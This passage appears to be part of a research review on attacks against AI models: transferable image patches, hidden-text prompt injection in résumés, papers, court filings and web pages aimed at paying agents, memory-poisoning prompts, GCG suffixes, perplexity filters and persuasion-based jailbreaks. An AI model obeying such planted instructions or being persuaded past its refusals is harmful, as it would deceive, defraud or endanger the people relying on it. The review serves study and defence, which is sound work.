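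Changing the model mattered far more. Aichberger and colleagues made one patch for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, and it worked on each more than 90 per cent of the time. They had left a fourth version from the same family out of the search, and the patch failed on it.

### Why image attacks often fail on other models

This failure fits the earlier results in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), which reports tests on more than 40 models. Pictures that got past one model's safety training rarely worked on another. Gibberish suffixes had transferred between models much better.

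Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that an attack on a model's input can transfer, while an attack on its internal numbers usually can't. Suppose a network turns an input *x* into a list of internal numbers φ(*x*) and multiplies it by weights *w* to get its output:

f(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

A second network can store the same information in a rotated form, Q⁻¹φ(*x*), and use weights that undo the rotation. The two networks then give the same output for every input, so any change to *x* affects them equally. Adding *δ* directly to the internal numbers is different:

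change in the first network = *w* · *δ*

change in the second network = *w* · (Q*δ*)

If *w* = (1, 0), *δ* = (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, the first network's output rises by 1. In the second network, Q*δ* is (0, 1), so the output doesn't change. With *H* internal numbers and a random rotation, the strongest attack on the first network has on average about √(2/(π*H*)) of its effect on the second, or about 1.2 per cent when *H* is 4,096. The attack is also as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way.

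A text suffix attacks the input, which is the same words for every model. Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts more like a direct change to the language model's internal representations. Their experiments mostly support this. Changes to pixels transferred between ten image classifiers, while changes to the classifiers' inner layers mostly did not. Text suffixes made on two vision-language models worked on some of 14 others, with success rates from 0 to 100 per cent. Altered pictures transferred only between models with similarly arranged internal representations.

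Other attacks do transfer, even to commercial models, when the goal is less exact. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model describe one picture as if it were another. For each of 1,000 pairs of pictures, they changed each pixel in the first picture by at most 16 levels so that three open encoders produced numbers closer to those for the second. They then showed the altered pictures to models they had not used to make the changes. GPT-5.4 gave a description that matched the second picture 44.5 per cent of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 50.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 76.8 per cent.

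Letting the models reason before answering made little difference, probably because the error occurs before the reasoning begins. Using only one encoder greatly reduced success, to 6 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 23 per cent on Claude. Yuan and colleagues call the altered pictures visually indistinguishable from the originals, although changes of 16 levels can appear as faint grain in smooth areas such as sky.

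The two sets of results are compatible. Encoders from different companies may represent a picture's subject in roughly similar ways, so an attack that changes the apparent subject on one model can also work on another. Making a model write an exact 33-token program depends on much finer details of one system. An attacker who knows only that the target is a commercial model can therefore more easily make it mistake a cat for a bus than make it run a chosen command.

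### Unseen words and unseen noise

Most hidden text is plain language in a channel that people don't see, as in Mark Riedl's white note to Bing, Howard's sixth problem, Graves's tags and the words in Trail of Bits' pictures. The optimised pixels in Aichberger and colleagues' patches are much closer to an adversarial suffix than to white text, because even if someone amplified the changes in a patch until they were obvious, nothing in them would spell out the program.

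This difference determines which defences can work. An assistant can read a picture of the displayed page instead of its extracted text. That would have removed three of Saxton's instructions and Howard's extra problem, but not the visible note, and it exposes the model to image-based attacks. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a gradient-free way to write instructions on a picture in a colour so close to the background that a person hardly notices them.

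Software can also strip out invisible characters, but much of it doesn't. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, tested 130 of them as a way for writers to mark their work and later detect whether a company had trained a model on it. All 130 survived on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub. Of six standard methods for cleaning training data, five removed none and the sixth removed seven. Fewer survived in PDFs, where at most 20 could be recovered, and only two with one common font. Removing every zero-width character would cause problems for several Indian scripts and many emoji, which need them. Graves suggests filtering only the patterns that encode messages.

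To counter pictures whose hidden words appear only when they are shrunk, Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users exactly what the model will receive. A preview would expose hidden words but not optimised pixels, because a picture containing those would still look normal. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that compares a picture with nine smaller copies and rejects it if words appear only in the copies. It cut successful attacks from 61 to 24 per cent on 70 test pictures without rejecting any of 70 harmless ones, but it has to read every picture ten times. Blurring or compressing the pictures made almost no difference.

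Saxton relies on limits outside the model. Once any part of his system has read a web page, a separate program blocks it from writing files, sending messages or running commands for the rest of that run. The block works however the instruction got in, including through pixels. But one of his six instructions was only to give a false answer about the price, and an assistant can do that without using a blocked tool.

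## Where has hidden text been used, and how often has it worked?

Outside researchers' own tests, people have hidden text for machines in résumés, scientific papers, court filings, exam questions and web pages. Most of the published figures count how often someone planted such text. They don't show how often it reached a language model, or how often a model obeyed it. The share of documents in which hidden text changes the result depends on all three:

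share affected = share with hidden text × share of those that reach a model × share of those that the model obeys

Suppose, for illustration, that the three rates are 1, 50 and 20 per cent. Hidden text would then change the result for one document in a thousand. A survey of documents would measure the 1 per cent rate, and a laboratory test the 20 per cent rate.

### Hidden keywords, from search engines to résumés

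Website owners hid text from people long before chatbots existed. About 25 years ago, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal, they put white words on white backgrounds to rank higher in search results. Early search engines ranked a page partly by its words, so a hotel could repeat "cheap rooms" hundreds of times in hidden text without spoiling the page for visitors.

Job applicants still hide text in their résumés. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company that took part in the study. They first used simple rules to find text that was tiny or almost the same colour as the background. They then used GPT-5 to classify the text as hidden on purpose or by accident, such as a leftover from a template.

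| | Applicant-matching product | Employers' recruitment systems |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Flagged for hidden text | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Share of flagged résumés with an instruction | 9.5% | 4.3% |

More than 90 per cent of the flagged résumés contained hidden lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, but no instructions. By these figures, only about 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained a hidden command. All the commands were in ordinary language, and Zhang and colleagues found no strings of the kind a search program produces.

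The rate of hidden text in résumés was between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, and was back at 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. These figures don't show a lasting rise, though the researchers describe a noticeable one over the past one to two years. Applicants in 2019 were probably trying to fool keyword matching, since few employers were using language models to screen résumés then.

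Zhang and colleagues call their 1 per cent figure a conservative lower bound, which is debatable because their own hand checks suggested that about one flag in seven was a false alarm. They also inspected 100 résumés that two detectors had passed and found no hidden text. That is reassuring, but if the detectors had missed hidden text in 2 per cent of the résumés they passed, a sample of 100 would still have about a 13 per cent chance of containing none.

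The study didn't measure whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job, because the records contained no hiring decisions. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which added self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed when many did. Hidden keywords on web pages have the same weakness, since a word repeated on every hotel's page can't rank one hotel above the others.

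Older search engines could only count hidden words towards a ranking, but a language model may treat a hidden sentence as an instruction. An attacker can therefore ask for anything the system is able to do, such as leaving out a paper's flaws or making a payment.

A hidden list of skills is harder to recognize as an attack than a hidden instruction because it reads like the rest of a résumé. Zhang and colleagues tried three existing detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two detectors, which look for suspicious commands, found only seven and five of the 100. The third found 87 but also flagged almost all the other résumés. Comparing the extracted text with the displayed page works better because it doesn't depend on the meaning of the hidden text.

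Phishers have also tried hidden text that contains no instructions. IT Brew reports that the email security company Sublime Security found phishing emails padded with invisible text, including an Adidas newsletter and an entire romance novel. The senders apparently hoped that the harmless text would lead an AI filter to classify the email as safe. Luke Wescott, an engineer at the company, saw a few dozen cases in one week but said of the method, "We did not see it work".

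### Notes to AI reviewers

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reporters found hidden instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. According to Smithsonian magazine, the authors had used white or tiny type to tell AI reviewers to give a positive review or not to mention any negatives.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for similar phrases and found them in 18 papers on the preprint server arXiv. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline of the review, with four strengths to praise and a few minor faults to mention. Many notes had identical wording, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

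Lin's search could only find notes that authors had left in the public versions of their papers. An author could hide a note in the copy sent to a conference and remove it before publication, so the true number may be much higher. The count also doesn't show whether any reviewer gave one of these papers to a chatbot.

One author defended the notes as a trap for reviewers who were using AI against the rules. Lin argues that a real trap would tell the AI to write something that exposed the reviewer without helping the author, such as a review of a different paper. The Transmitter reports that the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, have since set their own trap by hiding prompts in papers sent out for review. One reviewer, who saw some of the hidden text after converting a paper to a Word document, at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put the text there.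 He withdrew the objection when he found a hidden prompt in a second paper.

Early tests of the authors' hidden notes gave mixed results. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a test of a note that asked for a positive review without any negatives. The model's review was positive but still mentioned negatives, and the model had also rated the paper very highly without the note. In Lin's own test, hidden prompts made no difference when he explicitly asked the model for criticism.

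Small changes in wording could also matter. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, describes a test of one of the flagged preprints. The AI search service Perplexity repeated the hidden recommendation word for word. ChatGPT identified the paper as one of those in the news and advised accepting it only if the authors removed the prompts, but its response was much more enthusiastic after someone slightly reworded the hidden prompt.

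Larger experiments found that hidden text can be very effective. According to Journal Metrics, researchers in a 2026 *JAMA Network Open* study hid instructions in medical manuscripts and asked leading commercial models to review them. The models accepted none of the papers without the hidden text and 99.2 to 100 per cent with it, a difference that a general tendency to praise papers can't explain.

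In a study that *Scientometrics* published in July 2026, Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin hid instructions in 100 real papers and had ChatGPT and Gemini review them. Search Engine Journal reports that they tested five kinds of instruction in three positions in the document, with five repeated runs and 42,000 outputs in total. Some instructions pushed the review in a positive or negative direction. Others were meant to help organisers catch AI use by making the model refuse the task, send the reviewer to an outside web address, or mark its text with Cyrillic letters that look identical to Latin ones.

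| Payload | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | Over 98% | Over 98% |
| Refusal | Over 98% | Over 98% |
| Outside web address | Over 98% | Over 98% |
| Hidden letter watermark | 94.27% | 88.17% |

The study's preprint, *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, reports lower overall rates, 78 per cent for ChatGPT and 86 per cent for Gemini. These rates may be lower because the models often ignored instructions to write a negative review, the one type of instruction missing from the table, or because the two versions counted results differently. Instructions near the start of a paper had more influence than later ones.

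These rates apply only when a chatbot has been given the paper. Nobody knows how often reviewers do that, so the rates can't be combined with Lin's 18 papers to estimate how many reviews hidden text has changed. Lin cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the sentences in reviews for AI conferences, but a reviewer can use a chatbot to polish a review without giving it the paper.

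### Court filings

On 24 July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against a weight-loss surgery company, filed a motion in a Connecticut court that contained hidden instructions in three-point white type. The instructions were for any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with it and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling as an error. Reporters at 404 Media later downloaded the filings from the court system's website and found the hidden text themselves.

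The hidden text was discovered because it took up space on the page. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, write that Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white gaps while reading the documents on paper. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* instead says a court worker noticed that the spacing differed from Elliott's earlier filings.

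*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the judge's decision. After the court ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text, he hid more of it, including a joking greeting on the morning of his hearing. He told the court that he had been auditing its AI systems and that the later messages were a joke. The judge did not find this credible. On 6 August, the judge withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically, requiring him to file on paper, but allowed the lawsuit to continue.

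The hidden text had no effect on any ruling, because the court doesn't use AI to review filings. The judge still punished the attempt, comparing it to a private communication with the court, which is improper because the other side can't see it or reply. If Elliott had addressed the same request to AI systems in visible type, his opponent could have answered it.

In Brazil, two lawyers hid a command in white text on a white background in an employment claim at a labour court in Parauapebas. The court's AI tool, Galileu, identified the command while the judge was reviewing the claim, according to the security firm JetStream Security. The court fined the lawyers. Their client still won part of the claim because the employer had not defended it, according to a document from the Mato Grosso bar association, OAB-MT.

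A second Brazilian labour court, TRT-5, fined a party over a hidden command to grant every request in an appeal, and referred the matter for disciplinary and criminal investigation. The Hungarian news site Infostart, citing an OECD incident database, reports several such filings in Brazil in 2026 and no evidence that any changed a judgment.

### A trap for students

A history professor's trap is a rare field case where hidden text clearly reached models and worked. Jason Gibson of Alcorn State University in Mississippi set an online midterm question about the social and economic effects of the Industrial Revolution. In white text, he added an instruction for AI systems to include something out of place about Madagascar. Infostart, citing the technology site TechSpot, reports that Madagascar turned up in the answers of 32 of his 35 students.

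If all 35 students used AI, the instruction worked in 32 cases, or 91 per cent. If any of the other three wrote their own answers, the rate among AI users was higher. But this was not a controlled experiment, and some students may have copied from each other or used the same model.

The trap also had an advantage over a note hidden in a scientific paper, because a student who copied the whole question into a chatbot made the hidden sentence part of their own request, and nothing obvious marked it as untrustworthy. A reviewer who uploads a manuscript is asking the model to assess someone else's writing, so an instruction inside it should look more suspicious. For the trap to work, students also had to miss the reference to Madagascar or not care that it was there.

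### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Businesses have tried to influence what AI assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI services in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different promotional prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. The companies had put these prompts behind buttons, many labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens an AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations.

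These prompts are less hidden than white text. A user can see the prompt by hovering over the link, and it appears in the assistant's input box after the click. The attack works because few people read a long web address or check the text a button has entered.

If the assistant saves the instruction, it could affect advice weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button. In Microsoft's demonstration, a fictional website appeared in an assistant's stored memories as a trusted source. Microsoft did not measure how often the 50 real prompts worked, and says that results varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported in Copilot, its own assistant.

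All the prompts came from real businesses, and Microsoft traced the practice to free tools advertised as search optimisation for language models. Microsoft compares the technique to manipulating search results. However, an assistant may give a recommendation drawn from its memory without showing any alternatives or where it came from, whereas a search engine lists a manipulated result beside its competitors.

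### Pages that ask an agent to pay

An attack can do more harm when the model can take actions. In August 2025, three Israeli researchers showed that instructions in Google Calendar invitations could make Gemini open the windows and turn on the boiler in a real apartment, according to Search Engine Journal. They had told Google six months earlier, and Google added defences before they published.

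Criminals have built web pages with hidden text aimed at AI agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that poses as documentation for programming software. The site owner placed instructions off the edge of the screen and repeated them in metadata meant for search engines. The instructions tell an AI agent that it can fix an error by buying a $3 licence. The visible page also offers human developers a way to pay, so the fraud doesn't depend entirely on the hidden text.

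Zscaler gave an agent tools for browsing and paying, set no spending limit, and ran it on 26 different models in a closed environment with no real money. Four made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is 15 per cent of the models, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed, because Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model, and people may use some of the 26 far more than others. Zscaler sells products that detect such pages, so it has an interest in showing that the threat is real.

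A second website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text falsely described the site as official and instructed models to rank it first. Zscaler asked the models which sites they trusted. None trusted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. GPT-5.4 trusted it when given the page alongside other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 trusted it when given the fake alone. A person who had never heard of DeBank might also be more likely to trust a convincing copy without seeing the original.

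There is no sign yet that the payment page has defrauded a real agent. The criminals' cryptocurrency wallet had received some money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the small sum requested on the page.

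## Do machine-only attacks work better on current models than ordinary persuasion?

For text, the evidence suggests they don't. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared gibberish with readable attacks on AI agents that handled simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace chat. Each agent had an ordinary task, such as finding out who else was going to an event. The researchers planted text in the material the agent would read, to make it do something else, such as email a stranger.

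They made the gibberish with GCG, the white-box gradient search behind most adversarial suffixes. For the readable attacks, they used Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model writes several planted messages, a second scores how close each came to working, and the first writes new versions of the best ones. The first model, GPT-5, also had a list of strategies that included false authority and other social engineering. TAP needs only the agent's replies, not white-box access.

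On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time and GCG 24.1 per cent. In one test, both made the agent send a harmless email instead of looking up an event. TAP's message posed as an urgent order from a security administrator. GCG's message was a plain request to send the email, with meaningless fragments before and after it. In all the GCG attacks, the researchers kept the request readable and searched only for the tokens around it, so GCG's success rate also depended partly on meaningful text.

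Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's unstable search under a reasonable computing budget, and stronger methods such as those in *Claudini* might narrow it. Against GPT-5, the readable attacks worked only about 5 per cent of the time, and gibberish made on smaller open models did not transfer. The comparison was uneven because TAP could use GPT-5's replies while GCG had to run on other models, as it would for any attacker without access to GPT-5's weights.

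### People against search programs

Experts who attack language models by creative trial and error also routinely outperform automated methods, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They call gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and recommend methods that work with the text directly. With images, however, simple programs that needed little computation broke defences far more effectively than any person could.

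One reason is that gradients are a poorer guide to swapping tokens than to adjusting pixels, since a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Searching for text therefore takes a lot of computation. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) estimates that attacks like GCG take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. People have no feel for which pixels to change in an image, but they know the language that developers train the models on.

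This doesn't clearly show that meaningful text works better than gibberish, because some of the automated methods Nasr and colleagues refer to use a language model to write readable prompts, and human experts can use odd formatting or encoded text.

### Suffixes that fail on other models

Suffixes transferred between models less reliably in later tests than the 2023 results on commercial models had suggested. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy studied 13 open models and found that strings made on one model worked poorly and inconsistently on others.

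An earlier version of their study, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, links a model's resistance to its type of safety training. Models trained on judgements about which of two answers is better were extremely hard to steer with adversarial triggers, while those trained on example answers were less robust.

Even white-box access does not guarantee success. In *AnchorRep* (2026), researchers ran GCG for 500 steps on each of 100 harmful requests. The suffixes worked 77 per cent of the time on a Mistral model but only 5 per cent on Llama-3-8B. The researchers credit Llama-3's safety training for the lower rate, although a longer or better search might have found more working suffixes.

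Some results, however, favour machine-only attacks. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), GCG suffixes transferred better than TAP's readable attacks to two older commercial models, with success rates of 17 per cent against 9.5 per cent on GPT-4 and 15.5 per cent against 7.5 per cent on GPT-3.5. In the same study, GCG succeeded only 9 per cent of the time on Llama-2, far below the original GCG results. Success rates evidently depend heavily on the requests, the amount of searching and how researchers judge an answer. Gupta and colleagues' theory explains why text attacks can transfer, but it doesn't predict that any particular suffix will.

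### Screening out improbable text

Gibberish has another disadvantage, which is that software can recognise it. The usual measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁))

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "the cat drank milk" probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If a stray bracket with a probability of 1/50,000 replaces "milk", the perplexity rises to about 50.

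A filter can block any message whose perplexity is above a set limit, but a short gibberish suffix may not raise a long message's perplexity above that limit. If 380 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 4 and 20 gibberish tokens each have a probability of 1/10,000, the whole message has a perplexity of only about 6. A windowed filter avoids this problem by checking a few tokens at a time. A ten-token window inside the gibberish would have a perplexity of 10,000.

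Jain and colleagues tested both types of filter on GCG suffixes with five small open models. They set the limit just high enough to let through every harmful request without a suffix. The whole-message filter caught every suffix on four models and 99 per cent on the fifth, and the windowed filter caught every suffix on all five.

The windowed filter also flagged an average of 9 per cent of ordinary requests, ranging from 2 per cent with one model to 16 per cent with another. That many false alarms would be a serious problem for a public chatbot. If one message in 10,000 contained a suffix, a service that received a million messages a day would catch about 100 attacks and block nearly 89,000 harmless messages. Jain and colleagues suggest using the filter to select messages for further checks, not to reject them.

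An attacker who knows about the filter can make the search favour fluent text by adding perplexity to the loss:

L = (1 − α) L(target) + α L(perplexity)

The weight α sets how much fluency counts. At a weight of 0.1, nearly all of the 20-token suffixes passed the filter for whole messages, but only about 20 per cent passed the windowed one, and harmful requests succeeded about as rarely with these suffixes as without them. Ten-token suffixes succeeded 52 per cent of the time, but the windowed filter caught about two-thirds of them. These figures describe the search methods of 2023, and newer methods may more easily find suffixes that both work and pass the filters.

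As the search moves towards fluent text, it may produce text a person can understand, which makes the attack partly semantic. Batorski and colleagues' fluent but irrelevant prompts show that this doesn't always happen. Perplexity filters don't help against those prompts or against hidden text in ordinary language, such as the payment page that Zscaler tested.

### Classic persuasion techniques

Persuasion needs no search program, and psychologists have studied it for decades. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), including Cialdini, tried Cialdini's seven principles of influence on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it either to call the user a jerk or to explain how to make a regulated drug, both of which it should refuse.

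Each persuasive prompt had a control prompt of similar length and tone. To test authority, for example, the user said that Andrew Ng, a famous AI developer, had promised that the model would help. In the control version, the promise came from Jim Smith, who knew nothing about AI. The experiment ran every prompt 1,000 times, producing 28,000 conversations. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent overall, from 28.1 to 67.4 per cent for the insult request and from 38.5 to 76.5 per cent for the drug request (Schneier, 2025, *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*).

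In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment on newer models that reason before answering: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked the models about six regulated substances in 126,000 conversations. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent. Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

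| Principle | GPT-4o mini, insult: control | GPT-4o mini, insult: persuasion | Newer models, drugs: control | Newer models, drugs: persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32 | 72 | 25 | 35 |
| Commitment (a milder request first) | 19 | 100 | 47 | 83 |
| Liking | 28 | 50 | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity | 12 | 23 | 24 | 31 |
| Scarcity | 13 | 85 | 54 | 63 |
| Social proof | 90 | 96 | 57 | 76 |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 2 | 47 | 23 | 45 |

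The average gain fell from 39 points to 16. Meincke and colleagues suggest that reasoning made the newer models more resistant, and that the insult in the first experiment was an easier request. The easier insult can't explain much of the drop on its own, because the drug request in the first experiment gained 38 points, almost as many as the insult.

Compliance depended heavily on wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with one request 6 per cent of the time when it came from a woman the model had "never seen before" and 66 per cent of the time when it came from "your sister", according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine. Meincke and colleagues therefore warn against ranking the principles by these figures.

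Obvious persuasion could also backfire. In Dolan (2026), *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, two of the researchers say that compliance fell sharply when a newer model detected a tactic. To create time pressure less obviously, they put a countdown to a scheduled reboot in a long list of dull technical details. They also found that a model was more likely to comply when shown a survey in which people favoured the request, while a survey of AI systems had no effect. This is probably because models learn from human writing, in which people often follow other people.

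These percentages can't be compared directly with the success rates of suffixes. Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped, and Dolan's account indicates that they counted partial answers as compliance. Researchers usually test suffixes on requests that a model almost always refuses. Moving a borderline decision by 16 points could well be easier than overturning a firm refusal.

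### Persuading an agent to click

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tests agents on 18 tasks, using copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. The researchers planted persuasive messages in places an outsider could edit, such as reviews and event descriptions. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a link or button that led to an unwanted site.

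| Model | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 | 13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67 | 43 |

Each model faced 630 attacks, and the average success rate was 25 per cent. The low rate for Llama 4 Maverick may be due more to limited ability than to resistance, since the model completed fewer than a quarter of its ordinary tasks.

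The 25 per cent rate reflects persuasion and machine-aimed methods together, because every message combined one of Cialdini's seven principles with one of five methods aimed at models, such as false reasoning steps or an order to ignore earlier instructions. Another of the five methods added a tail of odd-looking words and codes. The researchers call this an adversarial suffix, but they used a fixed template instead of searching for an effective suffix. Messages with the tail worked in about 31 per cent of runs, against 15 per cent for those with an order to ignore instructions. Success rates by principle ranged from 18 per cent for unity to 32 per cent for social proof.

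Presentation could matter more than either machine-only text or ordinary persuasion. In a controlled test on one email task, attacks using buttons succeeded 46 to 66 per cent of the time and those using links 6 to 9 per cent, depending on the model. Mentioning the user's task in the message raised the average success rate from 3.3 to 18.6 per cent on a calendar task and from 6.7 to 16.7 per cent on a food-delivery task.

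The readable messages that fooled GPT-5 also fooled each of the other models 74 to 90 per cent of the time, but only 26 per cent of those that fooled DeepSeek-R1 worked on GPT-5. The researchers had not fitted the messages to any one model, which probably helped them transfer, whereas a suffix search can exploit details that only its target has.

### A human technique that sometimes backfires

Models may respond to persuasion differently from people, even when one human technique works on them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine models on a technique in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for less. In the original 1975 experiment on people, this raised agreement from 16.7 to 50 per cent, though later reviews found a smaller average effect.

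Each of Jordan's 60 small requests asked for the model's opinion on which institution of a certain type best fitted an allegation. The large version asked the model to rank all the institutions, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool. In another condition, the model first answered a neutral factual question on the same topic. The table shows the percentage of small requests that each model then answered.

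| Model | Asked directly | After a neutral question | After refusing the large request | Change from asking directly (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 | −2.2 |
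| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −23.0 |

The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could easily be chance. The other seven are statistically significant, but some are increases and others are decreases. Neither size nor general ability explains the difference, since the largest models from different companies changed in opposite directions. The neutral question reduced compliance on all nine models.

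To test whether refusing any large request would work as well, Jordan also had the models refuse one on an unrelated topic before the small request. Every model complied less often than it did after refusing the related request. Stepping down from a larger version of the same request therefore helped on every model, but on some models, having just refused something lowered compliance by more than the step down raised it.

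The technique also failed on refusals drawn from public benchmarks, where no model became significantly more compliant and Opus 5 became 13.3 points less compliant. Most of the refused requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code. Changing what the user asked for had a far larger effect than changing the lead-up. When Jordan rewrote 265 of the requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic, 263 were no longer refused.

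### Strength and kind

Developers can use success rates to decide which attacks to worry about, but these rates can't settle whether machine-only attacks differ in kind from the manipulation of people. An attack could succeed less often than persuasion and still work in a different way. Developers can also change an attack's success rate without changing how the attack works. For example, a perplexity filter might stop a suffix from reaching a model, but the model itself would be as vulnerable to that suffix as before.

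A high success rate for persuasion also doesn't show that a model responds to persuasion the way a person does. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered Jordan's small requests about equally often when asked directly. After refusing the large request, Opus 5 answered the small ones more than twice as often as when asked directly, while Gemini almost never answered them.

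## Are people open to anything similar?

No meaningless string is known to turn a person's refusal into agreement, as an adversarial suffix can with a language model. The closest evidence comes from pictures. When researchers alter a photograph using gradients from an image-recognition network, people's answers about it shift in the same direction as the network's, but usually by very little.

### Altered pictures flashed for a fraction of a second

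In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They used ten image-recognition networks to find changes that would make the networks mistake each subject for the other in its pair, such as a cat for a dog. They also added a layer in front of the networks that blurred the outer parts of the picture, roughly as the eye does. Pixel values changed by up to 32 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, enough for a person to notice on a screen.

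Thirty-eight people saw the pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to say what they had seen. For comparison, the researchers turned some of the changes upside down before adding them to the photograph, which kept the amount of noise the same but meant it no longer lined up with the picture. The last two columns of the table show results for a network that was not used to make the changes.

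| Pair | People less accurate than on plain photographs | People less accurate than with upside-down changes | Network accuracy, altered (%) | Network accuracy, upside-down changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 29 of 35 | 22 of 35 | 8.7 | 93 |
| Spider or snake | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 9.4 | 91 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 | 13 | 85 |

Most people did slightly worse on the altered pictures. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by several of the same researchers, reports that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down version. It lists the same number of observers for each pair, so it appears to describe the same experiment and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. The network's accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to about 10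 per cent.

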